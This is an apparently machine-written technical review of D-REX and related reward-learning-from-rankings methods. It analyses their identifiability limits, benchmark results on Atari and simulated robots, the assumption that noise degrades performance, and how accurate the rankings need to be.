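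Brown and colleagues also justify noise as an easy way to simulate demonstrations in environments that respond differently to actions. They cite a proof by Amin and Singh that a modest number of demonstrations from such environments can resolve reward ambiguity. The analogy is loose because the clone keeps choosing the same action in the same state, however often noise overrides it. A person pursuing a goal under new conditions would adapt to them, and the adaptation would reveal something about the goal.

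### What perfect comparisons leave open

Better data would remove only some of this ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. For error-free comparisons of complete runs, at least three kinds of change to the reward never affect the ranking. The first is multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and the second is changing the reward for events that can't occur in the environment. The third is potential shaping, which adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*, where h(s) is a number chosen for each state. Over a complete run, these additions cancel except for the h term at the starting state, so if h is the same for all starting states, every return shifts by the same amount.

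None of these changes affects which policy is best in the environment where the data came from, so a learner that only needs a good policy there can ignore them. They matter if the environment changes so that previously impossible events become possible, because the comparisons contained no evidence about the reward for those events.

A more serious gap is that a ranking shows which run is better but not by how much. When outcomes depend on chance, the best action can depend on the size of the differences. Suppose a safe action always earns 5, and a risky one earns 8 half the time and 0 otherwise. The risky action averages 4, so the safe one is better. If the 8 becomes 12, the risky action averages 6 and is the better choice. The three outcomes keep the same order, so error-free comparisons of them fit both rewards equally well. Skalse and colleagues conclude that such comparisons are not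 always enough to determine an optimal policy.

Their analysis implies that a judge whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model can be more informative than a perfect one. Such a judge errs often when two runs are close in quality and rarely when they are far apart, so the error rate over enough repeated judgements shows how large the difference is. D-REX's labels lack this information because the less noisy run is always ranked higher, regardless of the gap. The reward network still produces numbers of different sizes, but they reflect how easily it can tell the noise levels apart rather than how much better one run was.

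Skalse and colleagues also assume comparisons among all possible runs, including excellent ones, whereas D-REX has no comparisons involving runs much better than the clone's. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) addresses the ambiguity by studying the whole set of rewards that remain possible given a limit, set in advance, on how far from optimal the demonstrator may be. D-REX instead uses one reward (or an average of three), and only experiments can show whether that reward is good enough.

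### Results on nine tasks

Brown and colleagues compared D-REX with the demonstrator, the cloned policy and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). The scores below are average true returns, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column gives scores for training on a constant reward of +1 per time step, which they tried only on the Atari games.

| Task | Demonstrator, average | Demonstrator, best | D-REX | Cloned policy | GAIL | Constant reward |
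|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 (1,574) | 944 (208) | 2,700 (692) | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | 973 (96) | −116 (180) | 85 (86) | – |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 (2,222) | 1,269 (777) | 1,778 (787) | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 (16.5) | 29.8 (10.1) | 0.3 (0.4) | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 (88.4) | 83.4 (27.0) | 62.4 (24.0) | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 (9.8) | 8.6 (9.5) | −3.4 (3.8) | −5.3 |
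| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 (7,434) | 1,014 (721) | 738 (311) | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 (4) | 530 (110) | 554 (109) | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 1,123 (501) | 427 (187) | 365 (140) | 624 |

The HalfCheetah result is the most convincing. D-REX scored about five times as much as the demonstrator, with little variation, while GAIL fell short of the demonstrator and the clone's average return was below zero. Because the clone had copied the demonstrator badly, D-REX learned its reward from rollouts that were mostly worse than the demonstration, but the reward still favored better behavior.

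The Hopper result is less clear. D-REX's average was 77 percent above the best demonstration, but its standard deviation was three-quarters of its mean, so some rollouts very probably fell short of the demonstrator. GAIL did better and was more consistent, even though it only tries to resemble the demonstrator, which suggests that beating this demonstrator didn't require rankings. GAIL may have benefited from a bias towards long runs, like the one *DERAIL* found in some versions of it, since staying upright is half the task in Hopper.

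Brown and colleagues report an average improvement of 39 percent over the best demonstration in six Atari games, leaving out Q\*bert. This average isn't very meaningful because it combines a gain of 226 percent in Beam Rider with a fall of 168 percent in Pong. A Pong score is the difference between two players' points and can be negative, so percentage changes in it make little sense. The median is about 41 percent, which happens to be close to the average, but the gain in Seaquest is only 11 percent.

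An agent that received a constant reward of +1 per time step beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. In these games a player that survives keeps scoring, and the sigmoid gave D-REX agents the same incentive to survive. Beating the demonstrator there therefore isn't evidence that D-REX learned anything specific to the game. D-REX did better than the constant reward in all three, though, which suggests that it learned more than to survive. Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders provide stronger evidence, because D-REX beat the best demonstration in them and the constant reward did not.

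Brown and colleagues examined the reward network trained for Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine among sharks and enemy vessels. Of the screens they searched, the one with the lowest learned reward showed the submarine one frame before a shark hit it. The network had learned to penalise an imminent collision, which gives the agent a more immediate warning than the game score does.

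Brown and colleagues also compared the lowest score each player got in any of its recorded games. D-REX's lowest score was higher than the demonstrator's in six of the seven Atari games, including Breakout (62 against 17) and Enduro (152 against 37). Brown and colleagues describe the D-REX policies as safer, which is true in the narrow sense that the policies scored higher in their worst games, at least for the training run the researchers selected.

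### Pong and Q\*bert

The exception was Pong, where D-REX lost by an average of 9.5 points, while the demonstrator and the clone usually won. D-REX's worst game was a 21–0 defeat, the lowest possible score. Even training on a constant reward produced a better player than training on the learned reward.

The D-REX paper doesn't explain this failure, but the T-REX experiments suggest a possible cause. Brown and colleagues found that the reward T-REX learned for Pong had overfitted to the demonstrations and favoured long, close games. Among weak players, longer games go with higher scores, because a very bad player quickly loses 21–0 while a mediocre one keeps the rallies going and loses more slowly. The relationship reverses for strong players, who win quickly. If D-REX's reward had the same flaw, its noisy rollouts could not have corrected it, since they contained no dominant play.

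In Q\*bert, a character hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes their colour. D-REX scored about 27 times as much as the best demonstration by exploiting what Brown and colleagues call a known loophole that allows nearly infinite points. T-REX scored even more, reaching 32,346 when the best demonstration scored 800. Its policy repeatedly lured an enemy named Coily into jumping off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. The agent found this trick even though the T-REX reward predicted true returns poorly on better rollouts. An agent trained on a constant reward instead of a learned one scored 17,074. Very high scores in Q\*bert are therefore weak evidence of extrapolation.

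### What correct rankings achieve

T-REX uses the same pairwise ranking loss, but its rollouts are ranked by true return. It is a useful comparison because incorrect labels can't explain its failures. The table shows each method's score as a multiple of the best demonstration's score. It omits Hero, where T-REX scored 0 and D-REX wasn't tested, and Pong, where ratios make no sense.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX score | T-REX, multiple of best | D-REX, multiple of best |
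|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 40 | 27 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

T-REX improved on its demonstrations by more than D-REX did in five of the six games, and in Breakout and Enduro its final scores were more than twice D-REX's even though its demonstrations were worse. The comparison isn't controlled, because the demonstrations differed, but the source of the rollouts may matter as much as the accuracy of the labels. T-REX's rollouts came from an agent at successive stages of training, so they showed how play improves, while D-REX's showed a fixed level of skill getting worse as noise was added.

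Correct rankings didn't always help. In Pong, T-REX improved on its best demonstration, from −6 to −2, but still lost on average. In Hero, where the player navigates a maze, blows up walls and rescues people, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and T-REX scored 0. Brown and colleagues attributed this to poor extrapolation and the game's greater complexity.

Results on the simulated robots are similarly mixed. Brown and colleagues measured how far each robot travelled, averaged over five training runs. Given only the worst nine demonstrations, T-REX produced a HalfCheetah policy that travelled 46.9, compared with 12.5 for the best of those demonstrations, and a Hopper policy that travelled 15.1, compared with 3.7. Training Hopper on the true reward reached 15.9, only slightly further than T-REX. On Ant, a four-legged robot, T-REX failed when given better demonstrations. Its policy travelled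 7.3, while the best demonstration travelled 54.6. The learned return was also less closely related to the true return for Ant.

### How demanding was the test?

The demonstrators in the D-REX experiments were half-trained PPO agents, and Brown and colleagues used PPO again to train the new policy. This guaranteed that there was room for improvement and that the training algorithm could find it. In Theorem 1's terms, the demonstrator's shortfall was large from the start. The demonstrators had also been trained to maximize exactly the reward used for scoring, whereas a human demonstrator may be pursuing a different one.

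The demonstrators were weak by human standards too, and D-REX's scores were mostly far from expert play. The T-REX paper by Brown and colleagues lists the best demonstrations from the expert game tester used by Ibarz and colleagues. The tester reached 101,120 in Seaquest, 19,844 in Beam Rider and 803 in Enduro, while D-REX scored 801, 7,220 and 248. D-REX did better than the tester only in Breakout, with 94.7 against 79. Beating a poor demonstrator is still useful, since poor demonstrations may be all that is available.

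People also make different mistakes from half-trained agents. The nearest evidence on human demonstrations comes from a T-REX experiment on recordings of novice players, which Brown and colleagues ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best novice in Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It did worse than the best novice in Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600) and Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360), which both involve mazes and competing objectives, as Hero does. So learning a reward from ranked human demonstrations can work, but this experiment didn't test whether adding noise to a clone of those players would produce a good enough ranking.

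The choice of training run also favoured D-REX. Results in deep reinforcement learning vary with the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Brown and colleagues trained each D-REX policy with three seeds and reported the one with the best true return. On average, the best of three draws from a normal distribution lies about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the published scores are probably higher than a typical run would achieve. A user without the true reward would have to pick a run at random or by its learned return, which may be misleading. T-REX's Atari results have the same problem.

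This selection matters most where the margin was small or the variation large. The gains in HalfCheetah and Enduro probably aren't due to lucky seeds, but luck is harder to rule out in Space Invaders, where D-REX's average was 193 points above the best demonstration and its standard deviation was 501.

### Later re-runs

Independent re-runs would help settle this. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay re-ran D-REX in 2020 to compare it with their own method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), which estimates how fast noise degrades performance.

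The clearest recent re-test of D-REX is a 2025 capture-the-flag study by Crowley and colleagues. They gave D-REX the same cloned policy, noise levels and number of training pairs as their own method, then compared the learned returns with the true returns, including on less noisy rollouts that neither method had trained on. In every group of rollouts, D-REX's learned returns deviated from the true ones much more than their method's did. This is evidence against D-REX being able to extrapolate in long games against an opponent, although their method could use the score to discard wrong labels.

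Crowley and colleagues didn't train a policy on either reward, so their study doesn't test whether a D-REX agent can beat its demonstrator. In their trials on the Charles River in Boston, the boats ran the cloned policy, which won one game, lost one and drew one. Simulation also left little room for improvement, because the human players had won 47 of 50 games against the scripted opponent and the clone did even better.

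Other recent work builds on the ranking loss without testing the automatic labels. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) compares a new method with T-REX but not D-REX, on the grounds that D-REX keeps T-REX's formulation and loss and adds only a way to generate ranked demonstrations. That is reasonable for a study of loss functions, but how D-REX generates rankings is the part that most needs independent testing.

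## When does more noise mean worse behaviour?

D-REX labels a rollout by its noise level alone, so it relies on monotonic degradation, the assumption that more injected noise always lowers the expected true return. Under this assumption, the noise-performance curve, which plots expected true return against the noise level ε, falls steadily from the clone at ε = 0 to a purely random policy at ε = 1. The assumption concerns averages, so D-REX can still rank individual rollouts in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues call it a weak assumption and support it with a derivation and measured curves. The curves are the better support, because the derivation counts mistakes but ignores how much they reduce the return.

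### Counting wrong actions

Suppose every state has exactly one optimal action among the |A| available, and the clone picks it with probability β. At each step there are two ways to go wrong. With probability 1 − ε the clone chooses the action, and its choice is wrong with probability 1 − β. With probability ε the action is random, and a random action is wrong with probability (|A| − 1)/|A|. The overall probability of a wrong action is therefore

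$$p = (1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\frac{|\mathcal{A}|-1}{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

The share of wrong actions is linear in ε with slope β − 1/|A|, so it rises with noise exactly when β is greater than 1/|A|. A random policy picks the optimal action with probability 1/|A|, so the clone must pick it more often than chance for the condition to hold.

With four actions and β = 0.7, the share of wrong actions is 0.30 at ε = 0, 0.525 at ε = 0.5 and 0.75 at ε = 1. A rollout of 1,000 steps would therefore contain about 300, 525 or 750 wrong actions. If each step is an independent draw, the count varies by only about 15 either way, so rollouts from these three levels would almost never be out of order. Brown and colleagues make the same point with a Hoeffding bound, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws can differ from its expected value. With β = 0.2, the clone's share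 of wrong actions would fall from 0.80 to 0.75 as noise rose, so the noise ranking would be backwards by this count.

For a large number of actions, Brown and colleagues shorten the formula to p ≈ 1 − β(1 − ε). The short version rises with noise for any β above zero, which hides the condition on β. It's also inaccurate for small action sets. With four actions, it gives the random policy an error rate of 1 instead of 0.75. The derivation also assumes a finite set of actions, whereas the simulated robots choose continuous forces. A random force has no chance of matching the optimal one exactly, so applying the formula to Hopper or HalfCheetah would require counting forces within some tolerance of the optimal one as correct.

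The other simplifications are more serious. Brown and colleagues assume one optimal action per state, independent states, and the same β everywhere, none of which is true of the tasks they tested. In Breakout, several actions may be equally good while the ball is moving away from the paddle, so a random one often does no harm. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, object that noise does little harm while a robot is idle and much more mid-manoeuvre. States aren't independent either, because copying errors compound, and β is probably lower once a mistake has taken the clone into states its recordings don't cover.

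### From wrong actions to lower returns

Even a correct count of wrong actions wouldn't settle the return, because some mistakes cost nothing and others end the run. The exact condition follows from the policy gradient theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Let Q_ε(s, a) be the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the noisy clone. The slope of the noise-performance curve is

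$$\frac{dJ}{d\varepsilon} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a} Q_{\varepsilon}(s_t,a) - Q_{\varepsilon}\big(s_t,\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(s_t)\big)\right)\right],$$

where the expectation is over rollouts of the noisy clone. The bracket is the value of an average random action minus the value of the clone's own choice. More noise lowers the return if the clone's choices are worth more than random ones, averaged over the states that the noisy clone actually visits.

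Unlike the condition on β, this condition weighs each action by its consequences and each state by how much time the noisy clone spends there. A clone might choose well in 99 states out of 100 and still fail the test if it spends most of its time in the hundredth. The condition also has to hold at every noise level. If D-REX's requirement that the demonstrator be better than a random policy carries over to the clone, it guarantees only that the curve ends lower than it starts, and the curve could still rise in between.

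Brown and colleagues turn to a corollary about compounding errors to get from mistakes to performance. They adapt it from a 2010 theorem by Ross and Bagnell on how badly a cloned policy can do:

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(\cdot\mid\varepsilon)) \le J(\pi^{*}) + T^{2}\big(1-\beta(1-\varepsilon)\big),$$

where T is the number of steps in a rollout. According to the D-REX paper, this proves that the clone falls further behind the expert as ε rises. It doesn't. In the original theorem J is a cost, so the inequality limits how much more the clone can lose than the expert. The D-REX paper defines J as a return, and on that reading the inequality is trivial, because no policy can score more than the best policy plus a positive number.

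Rewritten for returns, the corollary gives a lower bound of J(π\*) − T²(1 − β(1 − ε)) on the noisy clone's return. This bound falls as noise increases, but the actual return can stay level or even rise. The bound is also too low to be informative. For a 20-step task with rewards between 0 and 1 and a clone that is right 99 percent of the time, it allows a loss of 23.8 at ε = 0.05, when the largest possible loss is 20. For a 1,000-step rollout with β = 0.7, it allows a loss of 300,000 before any noise is added, when the largest possible loss is 1,000.

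The main text of the D-REX paper overstates the theoretical result when it says that lower noise provably gives higher returns with high probability. Under the simplifications above, the appendix shows only that more noise makes wrong actions more frequent, so whether returns fall has to be measured.

### The measured curves

Brown and colleagues ran each clone for Hopper, HalfCheetah and the seven Atari games at D-REX's noise levels and plotted the average true return. They report that clones with little noise tended to do about as well as the average demonstration, and that performance then declined to that of a uniformly random policy at ε = 1. They call the decline "near-monotonic", which is fair but weaker than the assumption itself.

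These results are good evidence of an overall decline but poor evidence that each noise level is worse than the one before. The robot curves have 20 noise levels, with only five rollouts at each. In the final comparison of methods, the HalfCheetah clone averaged −116, with a standard deviation of 180. HalfCheetah's standard reward subtracts a tenth of the squared forces at six joints, which lowers a random policy's return by about 200 points over 1,000 steps. If the robot otherwise stays roughly in place, the whole drop from clone to random is around 100 points, or about 5 points per level. With that much spread, the average of five rollouts has a standard error of about 80. That is too imprecise to distinguish neighbouring levels, so it is no surprise that Brown and colleagues discarded robot pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3. Hopper has more room to decline, since its clone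 averaged 944 and a one-legged robot moving at random soon falls over.

The Atari curves use 20 rollouts per noise level but only five levels, so they wouldn't show a rise and fall between, say, ε = 0.25 and 0.5. The schedule also leaves out ε = 0, where the assumption that more noise means worse behaviour is most likely to fail in these games.

Later measurements don't fill that gap. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, found S-shaped declines in performance as noise increased in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, but they added the noise to fully trained agents instead of clones. Random actions sometimes help a poor clone, though they rarely help a well-trained agent.

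### Where noise improves the clone

The clearest case is Breakout, where the player has to press a button to release a new ball after the last one falls past the paddle. Brown and colleagues found that a deterministic clone may fail to press it, which stalls the game. The clone sees the same screen at every step, so it keeps making the same choice.

A little noise solves this. With four actions and ε = 0.02, random actions press the button once every 200 steps on average, and with ε = 0.25, about once every 16. The true curve for such a clone rises at first, because noise restarts the game, and falls later, when random movements make the paddle miss the ball. The slope formula also gives the initial rise, because a stuck clone spends nearly all its time in one state, where a random action is worth more than the clone's choice.

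If Brown and colleagues had started their noise schedule at 0 instead of 0.02, D-REX would have ranked the stuck rollouts above all the others. The lowest noise level appears in 1,600 of the 4,000 preference pairs. If the clone got stuck early in every game, most of those labels could have been wrong, and the network would have learned to reward a motionless screen. Starting at 0.02 was a sensible fix, but it relied on someone noticing the problem. A clone that needs more noise than that to get moving would still produce reversed labels at the lowest noise level.

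There is some evidence that mild noise can help a clone that isn't stuck. In the 2023 study *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, researchers added noise to the observations of cloned robot policies, both in training and when the policies ran. Small amounts slightly improved performance on PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and on a can pick-and-place task with few demonstrations. D-REX adds noise by replacing the policy's actions, not by disturbing its observations, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But it's a reason to check performance at low noise levels rather than assume that the clone performs best without noise.

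Noise can also turn a failure into a success by luck. *PROF* (2025), a method in which a language model writes candidate reward functions as code, treats noisy copies of expert rollouts as worse than the originals and prefers candidates that give the copies lower scores. It leaves the last step of each copy unaltered because that step often determines whether the run reached its goal, so noise there could reverse the outcome. This precaution suits tasks with a clear finish. D-REX has no equivalent, since it runs the noisy clone in the environment and uses the resulting rollouts regardless of outcome.

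Tasks where doing nothing is safest cause a different problem. Suppose a controller runs a delicate process that is best left alone, and one of its five actions is to wait. A fussy demonstrator waits only 10 percent of the time. Choosing actions at random means waiting 20 percent of the time, so noise makes the clone wait more often, and β is below 1/|A|. If the other four actions do equal damage, the noisier rollouts are better and D-REX ranks them the wrong way round. With a careful demonstrator who nearly always waits, performance would fall as noise increased, as expected, but it would be wrong to rank no-op rollouts last.

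The same reversal can happen when a clone is actively bad. Chen and colleagues (2021) note that a HalfCheetah controlled at random should stay in place, while one that runs backwards scores even lower. Adding noise to a backward runner therefore improves its score. D-REX excludes this case by requiring a demonstrator that is better than a random policy. A person can often check this by watching a few of the clone's rollouts beside a few random ones. The fussy controller is harder to catch because its activity may look like competence.

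### Where more noise makes no visible difference

The expected return can also fall at every noise level and still leave nothing to rank by. Suppose a task contains a passage of 20 steps, such as crossing a narrow beam, in which any random action causes failure, and suppose the clone alone always gets across. The chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-\varepsilon)^{20}.$$

| Noise level ε | Chance of crossing |
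|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | about 1 in a million |

Monotonic degradation holds here, since every increase in ε lowers the chance of success. But D-REX learns from a limited number of rollouts. At ε = 0.25, there is a 94 percent chance that all 20 rollouts fail, and at higher levels failure is practically certain. If all of these rollouts fail and only crossing the beam earns reward, the four upper levels of the Atari schedule have the same true return. Comparisons among those levels still make up 2,400 of the 4,000 preference pairs, and each one ranks one rollout above another that is equally good.

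The reward network would most likely fit these pairs using side effects of noise, such as jerky movement. It could rank the pairs with high accuracy without learning anything about crossing the beam. The remaining 1,600 pairs compare ε = 0.02 with higher levels and do contain useful evidence, since most rollouts at 0.02 succeed.

Noise levels concentrated between 0 and 0.1 would suit this task better. But the right range depends on how long the delicate passage is, and for a passage of 200 steps even ε = 0.02 would leave less than a 2 percent chance of success. Evenly spaced levels work best when individual mistakes can be recovered from. Recovery is fairly easy in running, because a robot that loses speed can pick it up again.

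*NoisyGRPO* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about images. It adds noise to the images and treats a higher noise level as a sign that the answer is probably worse. More noise went with less accurate answers up to a noise level of about 30 percent. Above that, the relationship held only after the researchers normalised the scores within groups, and they conclude that noise affects easy and hard examples very differently.

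The 30 percent figure doesn't apply directly to D-REX, because adding noise to images is different from taking random actions. The grouping result is more useful. If some starting positions are much harder than others, comparing a low-noise rollout from a hard start with a high-noise rollout from an easy one confuses the effect of noise with the effect of difficulty. D-REX doesn't match rollouts by starting position, though a simulator would often make that possible.

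### Inferring skill without adding noise

*Imitating the Imperfect* rejects the assumption in a single remark in its supplement, saying it "may not hold in more complex domains". The paper compares its method with D-REX in the text, but it doesn't include D-REX in its experiments or measure how performance changes with noise, so it adds no evidence against the assumption. The exceptions above make a stronger case. The paper does contribute a way to learn from imperfect demonstrators without adding noise.

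Its method, LEOS-IL, needs recordings from several demonstrators of different skill. It assumes that each demonstrator's recorded pairs of states and actions are a mixture of pairs from an optimal policy and pairs from a worse one:

$$\rho_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\,\rho^{\pi^{*}}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\,\rho^{\pi^{\mathrm{sub}}}(s,a).$$

Here ρᵢ describes how often each pair occurs in demonstrator *i*'s recordings, and αᵢ is that demonstrator's expertise, the share of pairs that come from the optimal policy. The program is not given the values of αᵢ or labels for which pairs are good.

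The program first trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each pair. Suppose two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data, with expertise 0.9 and 0.1. An optimal pair comes from the better demonstrator 90 percent of the time, and a suboptimal pair 10 percent of the time. If *f* is the probability that a pair is optimal, the classifier should attribute the pair to the better demonstrator with probability 0.1 + 0.8*f*. The program can therefore estimate *f* from the classifier's output. For example, an output of 0.7 implies that *f* is 0.75.

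The expertise values are unknown too, so the program starts with random guesses and alternates between fitting the scores given the current expertise values and re-estimating each demonstrator's expertise as the share of their pairs with a score above 0.5. It starts again if all the demonstrators come out nearly equal, because then knowing which demonstrator a pair came from gives no information. The data would fit equally well with good and bad swapped, so an expert checks the labels of five pairs to determine which is which. In a test on Ant, checking one pair worked about as well as checking five. The final agent trains on a reward that increases with the score, while the program keeps updating the scoring model on the agent's own behaviour.

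*Imitating the Imperfect* reports tests with six simulated demonstrators who supplied 5,000 pairs each. Their expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in a harder one. The table gives average true returns. "Best alternative" is the highest score among five other imitation methods trained on the same mixed data, including behavioural cloning and GAIL.

| Task | Worse policy in the data | Optimal policy in the data | LEOS-IL, wide range | Best alternative, wide range | LEOS-IL, low expertise | Best alternative, low expertise |
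|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,266 | 6,766 | 6,085 | 1,744 | 5,932 | 1,473 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,030 | 15,948 | 8,751 | 4,336 | 7,335 | 3,976 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 340 | 305 | 116 | 195 | 49 |
| Walker2d | 554 | 5,639 | 3,959 | 1,187 | 2,962 | 1,140 |

The margins over the alternatives are large, and the low-expertise results are impressive given that only a tenth of the data was good. But the agent scored below the optimal policy in every task, and in the wide-range HalfCheetah test it also scored below the dataset's average of 9,989. These experiments test whether a program can pick out good behaviour already in the recordings, whereas D-REX is designed to outperform everything in its recordings.

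The test conditions also suited the method. The researchers built each dataset by mixing pairs from one optimal and one worse policy, exactly as the formula assumes, whereas real demonstrators may each have their own weaknesses. The method also needs a setting for the share of pairs to treat as optimal during the agent's training. The researchers used the true share, which a user wouldn't know. On Ant in the low-expertise test, raising this setting from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the score from 5,932 to 1,757.

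LEOS-IL therefore replaces an assumption about noise with assumptions about how demonstrators differ. A user with several demonstrators of clearly unequal skill may find the new assumptions easier to accept. With a single demonstrator, as in the D-REX robot experiments, the method can't be used because its classifier has to distinguish between demonstrators.

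## How accurate must the rankings be?

Even when monotonic degradation holds exactly, many of D-REX's labels can be wrong. No single ranking accuracy separates success from failure. A network can learn a useful reward when a third of its labels are wrong by chance, but it can learn a harmful one from fewer errors if they all favour the same kind of behaviour.

### From policies to rollouts to snippets

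D-REX labels a rollout generated with less noise as better than one generated with more, and applies the same label to snippets drawn from the two rollouts. The label can be right about the two policies but wrong about the rollouts, or right about the rollouts but wrong about the snippets.

Suppose the mean return is 100 at one noise level and 90 at the next, and returns at each level follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. The difference between one rollout from each level then has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of √(20² + 20²), or about 28.3. The label is wrong whenever this difference is negative, which happens with probability

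$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{10}{28.3}\right) \approx 0.36,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two policies are in the right order, yet about 36 percent of the rollout pairs have the wrong label. With means of 100 and 40, the figure drops to about 2 percent.

Recording more rollouts doesn't change the share of wrong labels. If the means are 100 and 90 and each level has 20 rollouts, the two averages would be in the right order about 94 percent of the time, but 36 percent of the individual labels would still be wrong.

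Using snippets can raise the error rate. A 50-step snippet covers a twentieth of a 1,000-step rollout, so a gap of 60 points between rollouts shrinks to 3 points between snippets. If luck varies independently from step to step, the standard deviation shrinks only from 20 to about 4.5, and the error rate rises from 2 percent to about 32 percent. If each rollout is equally good from start to finish, the standard deviation shrinks as much as the gap does, and the error rate stays at 2 percent. A runner with a steady gait is close to the second case, while a game in which points come in bursts is closer to the first.

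### Leaving out the close pairs

In D-REX's robot experiments, Brown and colleagues dropped pairs of rollouts whose noise levels were less than 0.3 apart. They explain that this stabilised training by eliminating "negative samples", which presumably means pairs with wrong labels.

The same arithmetic shows why the rule helps. Suppose the mean return falls linearly from 100 at ε = 0 to 5 at ε = 0.95, with a standard deviation of 20 throughout.

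| Difference in ε | Gap in mean return | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 14% |
| 0.6 | 60 | 2% |

Across all 190 pairs of noise levels, 17 percent of the labels would be wrong. The rule removes 85 of those pairs, where 31 percent of the labels are wrong, and keeps 105, where about 6 percent are wrong. It also cuts the labelled rollout pairs from 4,750 to 2,625, which is a modest loss because each rollout pair can supply many snippets.

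The bigger loss is in fine distinctions. In this example, 69 percent of the discarded labels were correct, and they included every comparison between the clone at ε = 0 and the clone at ε = 0.25. The network therefore gets no direct evidence about what separates the clone's best behaviour from slightly worse behaviour, although these runs are the closest in the data to the ones it will have to score once the agent improves. The remaining labels for these two levels only show that each is better than much noisier ones.

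The rule also selects comparisons by their gap in noise, which may not match their gap in return. If performance collapses between ε = 0 and ε = 0.1 and then stays flat, the rule still keeps comparisons such as 0.4 against 0.9, where the label is no better than chance. Brown and colleagues describe no such rule for the Atari games. Neighbouring noise levels there are 0.23 or 0.25 apart, so the rule would have removed four of the ten pairs of levels.

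### How T-REX copes with wrong rankings

The T-REX paper has the most direct test of how many ranking errors a learned reward can tolerate. Brown and colleagues sorted the nine worst Hopper demonstrations by true return, then swapped randomly chosen neighbours in the list, using more swaps to produce more wrongly ordered pairs. They averaged nine runs at each error rate and found that T-REX tolerated up to about 15 percent wrong pairs.

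Nine demonstrations form only 36 pairs, so 15 percent is about five wrong pairs. If training used the usual 5,000 snippet comparisons, each wrong pair supplied about 140 of them, so the network was trained repeatedly on the same few mistakes. Such repeated errors are harder to overcome than independent errors across the snippets. But swapping two neighbours reverses only the comparison between them, so most of the errors involved demonstrations of similar rank. Random variation in D-REX's rollouts also tends to reverse close comparisons.

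Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with real human errors. They showed crud workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs of videos from the 12 demonstrations of each Atari game, described the game's goal, and asked which performance was better. They collected six answers per pair, used the most common one as the label, and dropped pairs where the result was a tie or "Not Sure". This left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs in each game.

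| Game | Ranking accuracy | Best demonstration | T-REX, crowd labels | T-REX, true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 253 | 221 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 0.03 | 587 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −13 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 655 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005 | 1,033 |

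With crowd labels, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The paper's main text gives the accuracy of these labels as 63 to 88 percent, but its appendix lists Enduro at 58.6 percent. Enduro is also the clearest case of bad labels ruining a reward, since T-REX learned the game well from the true ranking but scored almost nothing with the crowd labels.

This table doesn't establish an accuracy threshold of about 60 percent, because Beam Rider, with 34 correct pairs out of 54, had only four fewer wrong pairs than Enduro, with 34 out of 58. The Beam Rider result is also weak evidence, since a constant reward for staying alive led to a higher score there than T-REX reached with either set of labels. Q\*bert has a similar problem. The more informative successes are Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders, where accuracy was between 80 and 88 percent, though the margin in Seaquest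 was small. In Hero, accurate labels wouldn't have helped, since T-REX failed with the true ranking too.

The low accuracy in Enduro is odd, because a majority vote should correct independent mistakes. If each worker were right 60 percent of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority of six would be right on about 75 percent of the pairs where the vote didn't tie. So either the workers were close to guessing, or many of them made the same mistakes. Brown and colleagues expected some workers to click at random and regard these labels as a worst case.

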